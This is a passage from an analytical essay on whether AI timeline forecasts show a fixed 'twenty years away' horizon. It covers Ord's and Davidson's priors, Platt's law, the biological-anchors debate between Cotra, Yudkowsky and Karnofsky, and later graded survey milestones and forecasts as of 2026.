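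Ord does not discuss AI in that paper, but his results apply to any event that people are waiting for. Progress in AI presumably raises the hazard rate over time, and his formulas cover that case too. If the rate grows in proportion to the time elapsed and nobody knows how large it is, the median further wait settles at about 0.41 times the wait so far. The horizon would be about 20 years after 48 years of research and 27 years after 66. It stops growing only if the hazard rate rises exponentially or faster.

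The horizon's growth also fades if the forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some minimum. If she were sure only that the rate was at least 3.5 per cent, her horizon would rise towards twenty years and level off. This is probably the most charitable explanation for a horizon that never changes, but it is hard to see what could have justified such certainty in 1960.

### Davidson's priors

Laplace's rule is seriously flawed as a guide to AI. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that with one-year trials it would have put the chance of success at 50 per cent in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, from 83 per cent with two-year trials to 99 per cent with one-month trials.

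*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the dependence on the length of a trial. After T years without a success, its formula puts the chance of no success in the next t years at 1/(1 + t/T), so the median further wait is T. Again counting from 1956, this gives AI a 22 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years of 2026. Sevilla and Erdil warn that, like Laplace's rule, the formula does badly when there were good reasons from the start to expect a long wait.

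Davidson tries to include such reasons. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received an annual report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The person doesn't know how close the research has come, but does know that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

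The most important number in his model is the chance of success in that first year. If it is 1 in N, then with his preferred setting for how fast failures lower the estimated chance, the median wait starts at N − 1 years and grows by one year with each failed year. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2.

To choose the first-year chance, Davidson looked at eleven comparably ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often technology transforms work and society, and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures. Each conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and thought anything above 1 in 50 would be difficult to justify.

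A forecaster who expected AI in twenty years when the field began had to assume about a 1 in 21 chance of success in the first year. Even Davidson's upper limit of 1 in 50 implies a median wait of 49 years. By this standard the forecasters of the 1960s were too optimistic, regardless of whether later forecasters repeated their horizon. But Davidson calls all his arguments for particular values fairly weak, and he chose his comparisons in 2021, knowing that the early forecasts had failed.

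In the model, people who expected AGI soonest should also revise their estimates most after the failures. After 64 years without AGI, an initial annual chance of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 364, while an initial chance of 1 in 21 falls to 1 in 85. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving by 2036. It is much stronger evidence against the assumptions of someone who had expected AGI within twenty years.

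With trials counted in calendar years, his central value gave a 4 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. He then allowed a trial to be defined instead as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the next decade would contain many trials, which raised the chance. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100. A forecaster's horizon could therefore shrink in years while AI remained absent, because even if the expected number of remaining trials grew, the trials might happen faster.

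A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong summary of Davidson's model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI or to give that trial a probability. Research certainly isn't a series of identical trials, but Davidson replies to this kind of objection that his approach doesn't depend on them. People can directly judge whether the resulting probability distribution over the total effort required looks sensible. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their annual probabilities were within a factor of two of his. A bigger limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the model omits evidence about progress. He meant its figures as a starting point for people to revise using that evidence, a great deal of which has appeared since 2021.

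### How much the missed dates count for

A horizon of twenty years can follow from sound reasoning and still rest on a false assumption. If Anna was right in 1960 that a world without human-level AI had a half-life of twenty years, then the 66 years to 2026 are 3.3 half-lives, and there was only a 10 per cent chance that such AI would still not exist. With a half-life of sixty years, the chance would be 47 per cent. Assuming that none of today's machines counts as human-level, someone who found the two half-lives equally plausible in 1960 should now give the longer one a probability of about 82 per cent.

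The record is also evidence against Beth's original forecast. In 1960 her wide distribution gave a 12 per cent chance of no human-level AI by 2026, only slightly more than Anna's forecast did. Beth's advantage is that she revised her forecast as the years passed, while Anna in 2026 would still be quoting a rate that the record makes doubtful.

An outcome with a 10 per cent chance is unusual, but it isn't a refutation. Counting each failed forecast separately makes the case against the forecasters look far stronger than it is, because the forecasts all concerned the same event. Fifteen of the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied had failed by 2012. If each had an even chance of coming true, independently of the others, all fifteen would fail about once in 33,000 tries. But with Anna's hazard rate, there was about one chance in six that AI would still not exist in 2012, however many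 forecasts had been made for earlier dates.

Separate periods of time provide separate evidence. Since 1960 there have been three complete, non-overlapping periods of twenty years, and human-level AI did not arrive in any of them. If it had an even chance of arriving in each, that would happen one time in eight. The many failed forecasts therefore amount to about three tests of the claim that AI has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. A success would also have been limited evidence, because if AI had arrived in 1984, everyone who had predicted 1985 would have looked skilful, including those who had guessed.

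### Telling a habit from ignorance

A biased forecaster and an ignorant one can both say "twenty years", so the number alone can't distinguish them, but three other features of a forecast could.

One sign of bias is too narrow a range around the predicted date. Someone who knows little about when the machine will arrive should give a wide range, and Good's 1959 range of 13 to 30 years looks far too narrow. If it covered one standard deviation either side of his median, he gave about a 1 in 700 chance that the machine would still not exist in 2026. Beth, whose median was the same, gave 12 per cent. But Good's guess assumed that the machine would be built within a century. If he left a 40 per cent chance that it would take longer or never be built, its absence in 2026 would not have surprised him much.

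Armstrong and Sotala's analysis can't settle the question for the other forecasters, because it reduces each forecast to a single year. Some recent forecasters have stated very wide ranges. Ord argues for such ranges in his essay *Broad Timelines*, and notes that even Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave transformative AI only a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current American presidential term and a 24 per cent chance of arriving after the next two. A reader commenting on the essay puts Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for artificial superintelligence at 2027 and 2195. Such a wide forecast avoids false precision, but it would take a very long time to prove wrong.

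A sensible forecaster's horizon should also respond to news, lengthening when a promising approach fails and shortening when one works. The survey medians have responded this way in recent years, moving much closer as language models improved. But a constant horizon doesn't prove that a forecaster ignored the news. The passage of time should lengthen Beth's horizon and good news should shorten it, so her horizon could stay constant by coincidence even if she responded properly to both. Comparing what the same people predicted just before and just after a particular surprise would reveal more, but the old collections have too few repeat forecasts for that.

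The direction of forecasters' errors would also help show whether they are biased. A forecaster who is merely ignorant should give dates that are too early for some events and too late for others, while one led by hope or the wish for attention should give dates that are too early nearly every time. Predictions of human-level AI can't show this difference on their own, because until it arrives, every predicted date that has passed was too early. Testing for bias this way requires other events that people predicted far in advance.

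### Fusion, rockets and climate

People tell the same joke about nuclear fusion power, usually with thirty years instead of twenty. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Peter Turchi (2022) recalls a different pattern from his sixty years in the field. The reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and thirty when they were thirty. He thinks a commercially viable reactor could now be more than fifty years away.

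This nearly matches Carl's series. If Turchi remembers correctly, fusion forecasts followed the pattern they should for people whose only evidence was that fusion had not yet worked, although the forecasters presumably knew much more. Turchi blames optimism and enthusiasm, which he thinks drive predictions early in a technology's development, when there are few hard facts. The horizons he remembers don't show which explanation is right. They are also one physicist's recollection of many briefings, not a count, and he was working for a fusion company when he wrote the letter.

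Turchi's other example is electric rocket propulsion. People used to joke that it was always thirty years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it, so the receding date was no sign that the technology would never come. Turchi thinks electric propulsion benefited from frequent tests with quick results, which let engineers measure progress by something other than the years already spent. Fusion experiments are too large and expensive to repeat so often. AI is closer to electric propulsion in this respect, because researchers can train and test new systems within months, which gives forecasters more to go on than the time elapsed.

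Predictions of environmental catastrophe come closest to a fixed horizon. The University of Bath's *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024) reports on a collection of dated predictions of a climate apocalypse, in which the average horizon was 22 years for the 11 made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 made afterwards. The averages are strikingly close, but eleven predictions are too few to show much about what people thought before 2000. The collection may also favour short horizons, as collections of AI predictions probably do.

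The case for bias is stronger here because some of the forecasters were so confident. One of the researchers, Rode, said that Paul Ehrlich had described his predictions of environmental collapse, which go back to 1970, as having "near certainty". Ignorance can't excuse a forecast like that. If a person is 95 per cent sure of a catastrophe within twenty years and it doesn't happen, their own estimate put the odds against that outcome at 19 to 1. The odds against two such failures would be 399 to 1, far longer than those against Beth's three misses at even odds. Some of the warnings were conditional, though, and these are hard to score when people have taken some action. Rode mentions Prince Charles, who warned of ecosystem collapse if governments and others did not act.

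### Why nobody has a good score for long forecasts

These comparisons cover a handful of cases that people remember because they make good stories. A proper test would take a large set of old forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and check how often they were too early. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such a test of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few studies and commissioned a follow-up to one, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

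Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If so, the forecast was roughly right, and if not, it was an early and mistaken prediction of something like human-level AI. Even forecasts with exact wording can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the two sources the follow-up study found had no figures for that year.

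Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90. The collections of AI predictions have the same gap, so we can't tell whether most of the early forecasters were overconfident or unlucky. Muehlhauser adds that the organisers of these exercises often had no definite plan to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to care about accuracy.

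It is also hard to tell how difficult each forecast was. Anyone can be right about population growth by predicting that it will continue, so a score means little without a simple method to compare it with. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, solved this by asking questions with a fixed list of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. Random guessing gets such a question right a third of the time, which gave him a baseline for his experts. People often cite his results as showing that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years, but Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than that claim had led him to expect. Very few of the forecasts with horizons of ten years or more had come due when Tetlock published his 2005 book on the project, so the book could show little about horizons like those in the AI forecasts. There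 is also no obvious equivalent of random guessing for the date of human-level AI. Anna, Beth and Carl are three reasonable candidates, and in 2023 their answers ranged from 20 to 68 years.

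## Whether today's agreement among forecasting methods repeats the old pattern

By 2022, several different ways of forecasting AI gave dates around the middle of the century. A model based on the amount of computation in the human brain gave 2052, as did the forecasters on Metaculus, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave about 2060. Scott Alexander (2022) compared these dates in his blog post *Biological Anchors* and described two ways to interpret the agreement. An optimist could say that good methods agree because they all lead to the truth, just as hundreds of different proofs of Pythagoras's theorem reach the same result. A pessimist could suspect that the forecasters had all fudged their figures, perhaps without noticing, until they got a date that sounded reasonable.

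### Platt's law

Pessimists suspect that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date it is made, an idea known as Platt's law. Yudkowsky (2021) stated it in that form in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, crediting Charles Platt and pointing to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, then mentioned Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for the last thirty years". This is weaker evidence of a fixed horizon, because it tells us how long people had been making such claims, and Vinge doesn't report Platt as saying how far ahead they had placed AI. Vinge seems to have taken the remark as a warning that "within thirty years" never goes out of date if people keep repeating it, because he went on to name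 fixed years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has about four years to run.

The table lists forecasts that Yudkowsky and Alexander discuss in their essays.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What the forecast was about | Predicted date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Strong AI | About 2010 | 22 years |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | By 2023 (range 2005 to 2030) | 30 years (12 to 37) |
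| Yudkowsky | 1999 | A self-improving AI that far surpasses people | 2020 | 21 years |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2001 | A $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain | 2023 | 22 years |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 | 32 years |

Only Vinge's headline figure and Cotra's median are close to thirty years. The other three horizons fit the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year band better, and Kurzweil's 2023 date was for hardware. Even if all five were close to thirty years, forecasts that come up in an argument about the law could not establish it.

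The larger collections don't single out thirty years either. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a reply to Yudkowsky, fitted a line to the forecasts that AI Impacts had collected. With every forecast included, the line implied that someone writing in 2020 should expect AI more than thirty years ahead. Barnett then removed all dates after 2100, a cut he admitted was arbitrary and which can only shorten the median, and got a median horizon of 25 years. Another comment, *I feel like a big crux is whether Platt’s Law is true*, gives a plausible median of about 35 years for forecasts made since 1994. The typical horizon is therefore 25 or about 35 years depending on which forecasts are included, so the law can't be stated more precisely than "a few decades".

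### The exchange over biological anchors

Yudkowsky was reacting to a forecast by Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report estimated when someone could afford to train a neural network comparable to the human brain. She defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require a machine about as smart as a person.

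Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and allowed a machine ten times as many. She then estimated in six ways how much computation it would take to train such a machine. Three of these "anchors" treat it as an ordinary neural network and give 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 operations, depending on how long it must work on a task before getting feedback on whether it succeeded. Another uses the computation a brain does while a person grows up (10^24), and another all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors (10^41). The last treats the human genome as the thing to train (10^33). Cotra weighted the anchors and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

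In her model, the cost of training falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, while the amount companies are willing to spend rises. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year the two meet. She gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

The anchors' computation requirements span seventeen orders of magnitude, yet Alexander noticed that four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The shared growth rate explains much of this agreement. If the effective computation available for training grows 3.6 times a year, roughly as Cotra expected, an anchor that requires a thousand times as much computation gives a date only about five years later. The agreement is therefore weak support for a date near 2050, because an error in the growth rate would shift all the anchors' dates together.

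Moravec had made a similar argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Yudkowsky, he used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. People can graph only the first, and not knowing one of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

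Yudkowsky adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he thinks the same is true of how they use computation. In his view, Cotra corrected Moravec's mistake of leaving out training but kept the faulty method. In his essay, which is an imaginary dialogue, the character speaking for Open Philanthropy mentions an input for progress in algorithms, and Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which adjustable number let the model arrive so exactly at thirty years.

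Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, replied for the organisation in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), saying that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. Cotra had dated one expensive route to transformative AI, and AI will come sooner if somebody finds a cheaper route first, so her date is something like a soft upper limit. She then treated it as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, could cause delays. In a separate post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses critics have pointed out.

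He also denied that the method leads automatically to thirty years. His own median was about 2060, forty years after the report, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and arrived at fifteen years or less. This is a good answer to the criticism that the model always produces thirty years, but a poor one to the broader criticism that the inputs are loose enough for people to get whatever date they already believed.

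Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, or earlier as Yudkowsky expected, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 will look impressive, because most people at the time thought nothing of the sort was close. "A few decades" would then have been a good answer for decades, and Cotra's giving it again in 2020 would not count against her. This weakens the complaint that she resembled earlier forecasters. But if "a few decades" was a good answer, it was equally good from people who had guessed, so being roughly right gives no particular credit to the method. Moravec's forecast is also less impressive when judged by its own dates. If AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken 42 years instead of the 22 he expected.

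### What new figures did to the estimate

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2052 to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), so her horizon fell from 32 years to 18 in two years. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and it gave 2043. John Crox then compared the assumptions with what had happened between 2020 and 2025, using measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field.

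Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms. They expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured gain was about 200 per cent. Effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, not the 3.6 they had expected. Alexander estimates that the model requires effective computation to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured rate. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured figures, it gave a date of 2030.

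Yudkowsky was therefore right that the answer depended heavily on one adjustable number, the assumed speed of algorithmic improvement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her best source showed that the computation needed for an image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because she thought a general skill should be harder to improve than a narrow one. Her reason makes sense, and nothing suggests that she picked the number to reach thirty years. When Alexander changed several inputs at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of his changes brought AI closer while others delayed it, so they partly cancelled out.

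If the model had merely reproduced Platt's law, its updated forecast should still have been about thirty years away, but it was five. The pessimist can reply that 2030 matches the current mood, as Alexander notes. Crox took his inputs from measurements, but people might have looked harder for a mistake if his answer had been 2055.

### Direction and date

In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that the shift is more credible because these independent methods agree.

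The argument has some force because a fixed horizon would have moved the predicted dates later as time passed, and they have moved earlier instead. The methods all indicate that something has changed, which is different from all producing the familiar figure of twenty years.

"Independent" is too strong a word, however. Alexander pointed out that the Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report before they settled on the same year. Since then the researchers, forecasters and modellers have all watched the same language models improve. If that is why they all changed their minds, they were reasonably responding to evidence. But it was largely the same evidence, and if it misled one group it probably misled the others. Sarma and colleagues caution that all the methods share significant limitations, including a lack of forecasts that have come due and of outside checks on the influential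 models.

The methods agree much less on dates. Two sources in the table are newer than the RAND report. The Metaculus dates come from its list of questions on AGI as of July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026, based on answers from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on questions whose answers are now known.

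| Forecast | What has to exist | Median year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | An AI researcher so good that a company would sooner lose all its human ones | 2027 (expected year) | 1 year |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: passes a college entrance exam and a Turing test, plays video games | 2028 | 2 years |
| Davidson's model, rerun by Crox in 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 | 5 years |
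| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: also answers expert questions, passes programming interviews and assembles Lego | 2032 | 6 years |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 18 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | 21 years |
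| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 24 years |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that can automate every occupation | 2098 | 74 years |

The Institute's two dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. The median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80 per cent. Without the assumption, the year with even odds would be later than 2050.

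The horizons run from one year to 74. Definitions account for some of the spread, since the easier targets tend to be at the top of the table. Sarma and colleagues found that wording alone can shift a survey's answer by ten to fifteen years. But definitions can't account for all of it. AI Impacts' researchers gave an earlier date for AI doing every task, including the physical ones, than the Institute's experts gave for AI matching good professionals at desk work, even though doing every task sounds harder.

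The only horizons in the table between 15 and 25 years come from opinion surveys. Metaculus, whose forecasters build up a public score, now gives far shorter horizons, as do the model and the AI Futures Project. If the old pattern survives, it is in the surveys, though AI Impacts' respondents did not reach the 15-to-25-year range until 2023.

### How much agreement inside the band is worth

Agreement on about twenty years deserves less trust than agreement on some other number, because habit alone could produce it. Suppose, as a made-up example, three methods all put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. If habit leads each method to a forecast in that range with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all three will fall there with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

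If the methods track the truth, they will land in the band together mainly when the truth lies there. If the truth has a 0.2 chance of lying in the band, and each method then has a 0.7 chance of landing in it, the chance that all three do so is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.07. They could also all land there by mistake, but that adds almost nothing. The agreement is therefore about seven times as likely if habit produced it. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 88 per cent sure that habit produced the agreement.

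Agreement outside the band is evidence against the habit. Suppose a method that tracks the truth lands in the band one time in ten when the truth is outside it. The probability that all three methods land outside the band is then 0.59, compared with 0.008 if habit is pulling them in, a ratio of about 74 to 1 against the habit. This is only evidence against a pull towards twenty years, though. If forecasters now habitually say "about five years", agreement on five years would be just as suspect.

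The figures are illustrative, and the conclusion weakens if they change. As with the failed forecasts, the agreement is weaker evidence if you already had good reason to expect human-level AI in about twenty years. If the three methods are one opinion counted three times, the agreement would favour the habit by less than four to one.

Neither hypothesis fits the five sources in the table well. If we use Metaculus's harder question and AI Impacts's question about tasks, two horizons are inside the band and three are outside. With the same made-up probabilities, that split has a 0.5 per cent chance under the habit and a 0.8 per cent chance under truth-tracking, so it hardly shifts the odds. The two hypotheses are also too crude for this case, because the five sources are predicting when different kinds of machine will arrive, and no single date would be correct for all of them.

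### Running a method on old data

Running a forecasting method as though in an earlier year shows whether it has a fixed horizon built in. If it gives 2050 when run from 1990, 2005 and 2020, its horizon shrinks as the date approaches, as it should. A method that gives 2020, 2035 and 2050 from those same years always puts human-level AI thirty years away, as Platt's law describes.

In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's representative claims that Cotra's report tries this and gets about 2050 each time. Yudkowsky replies that hindsight makes the exercise too easy, because somebody looking back can choose the trend that turned out to matter from a thousand possible ones. He does not recall anybody picking it out in advance. This is a strong objection. Moravec's own method would have given about 2010 in any year from 1988 to 2008, because extending a steady trend to a fixed target always gives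 the same date. The date moves later only when the old one fails and somebody chooses a new target, as Cotra did by adding the computation needed for training. Any pull towards a comfortable horizon would act on that choice, so rerunning the arithmetic would not reveal it.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's model against past progress. The model treats better algorithms as a steady reduction in the computation a task requires. He argued that if algorithms improved only in this way, a program using only the techniques of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first reached that level, a conclusion he finds absurd.

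Chess results that Alexander quotes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggest that both sides have a point. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, but the old algorithms basically can't reach modern strength with any amount of computing power. A steady reduction in required computation therefore describes how much less today's methods need to match older results, but it is a poor guide to what the older methods could have achieved.

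Crox's comparison is a cleaner test because Cotra committed to growth rates before the data existed. But it checks only her model's inputs, since the model's target can't be checked until someone builds human-level AI.

### Milestones that have already come due

Predictions about smaller milestones can be checked sooner. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked the 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Their median year for the history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right. The outcome fell outside their 90 per cent range only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

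These researchers' forecasts showed no sign of the one-sided error that wishful thinking would produce. But most of the milestones were only about ten years ahead, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts of twenty years or more.

AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, and the answers look much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers' median date and none arrived later. But none could have been late when he graded the answers in 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024.

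Other details are harder to explain away. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving as early as they did. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five of them, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. The researchers even gave 2027 for a poker milestone that AI had reached in 2019, though a question about something that had already happened may have confused them. The order in which they expected the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

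Asking the same questions twice also gives a small test of the fixed horizon. If the researchers had placed each milestone the same number of years away in both surveys, its median date would have moved six years later. It typically moved three years later, about halfway between a fixed horizon and a fixed date.

The individual answers suggest how forecasters might come to give the same horizon out of habit. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead and six were exactly ten. Researchers who aren't sure apparently pick a round number of years, although AI Impacts may have encouraged this in 2016 by asking some of them about the chance of success by 2026. Alexander suggests that such numbers mostly express an attitude, for instance that a problem is hard but not hopeless, and that people with the same attitude will give the same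 number in any year. But the most common number fell from ten to five between 2016 and 2022, so the attitude seems to have changed too.

Specialist forecasters do better, though less well on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasters beat a simple rule based on past frequency by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 on the whole set. Their advantage on AI was therefore about 70 per cent as large as their overall advantage, though Alexander describes it as about half. Most Metaculus questions resolve within a year or so, so the analysis tests short-range skill.

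Recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, also suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026). That is a reason to suspect that the experts' median of 2050 is too late, but it isn't proof, because an AI can do very well on benchmarks and still fail at much of what a professional does.

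It should now be possible to grade the 2016 answers more fairly. By the end of 2026, the researchers' median dates will have passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, so late arrivals will count as well as early ones. The four exceptions are deciphering an unknown language from a text like the Rosetta Stone, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, matching the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest, and writing a best-selling novel. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers brought their dates for the last three forward by 29, 24 and 14 years.
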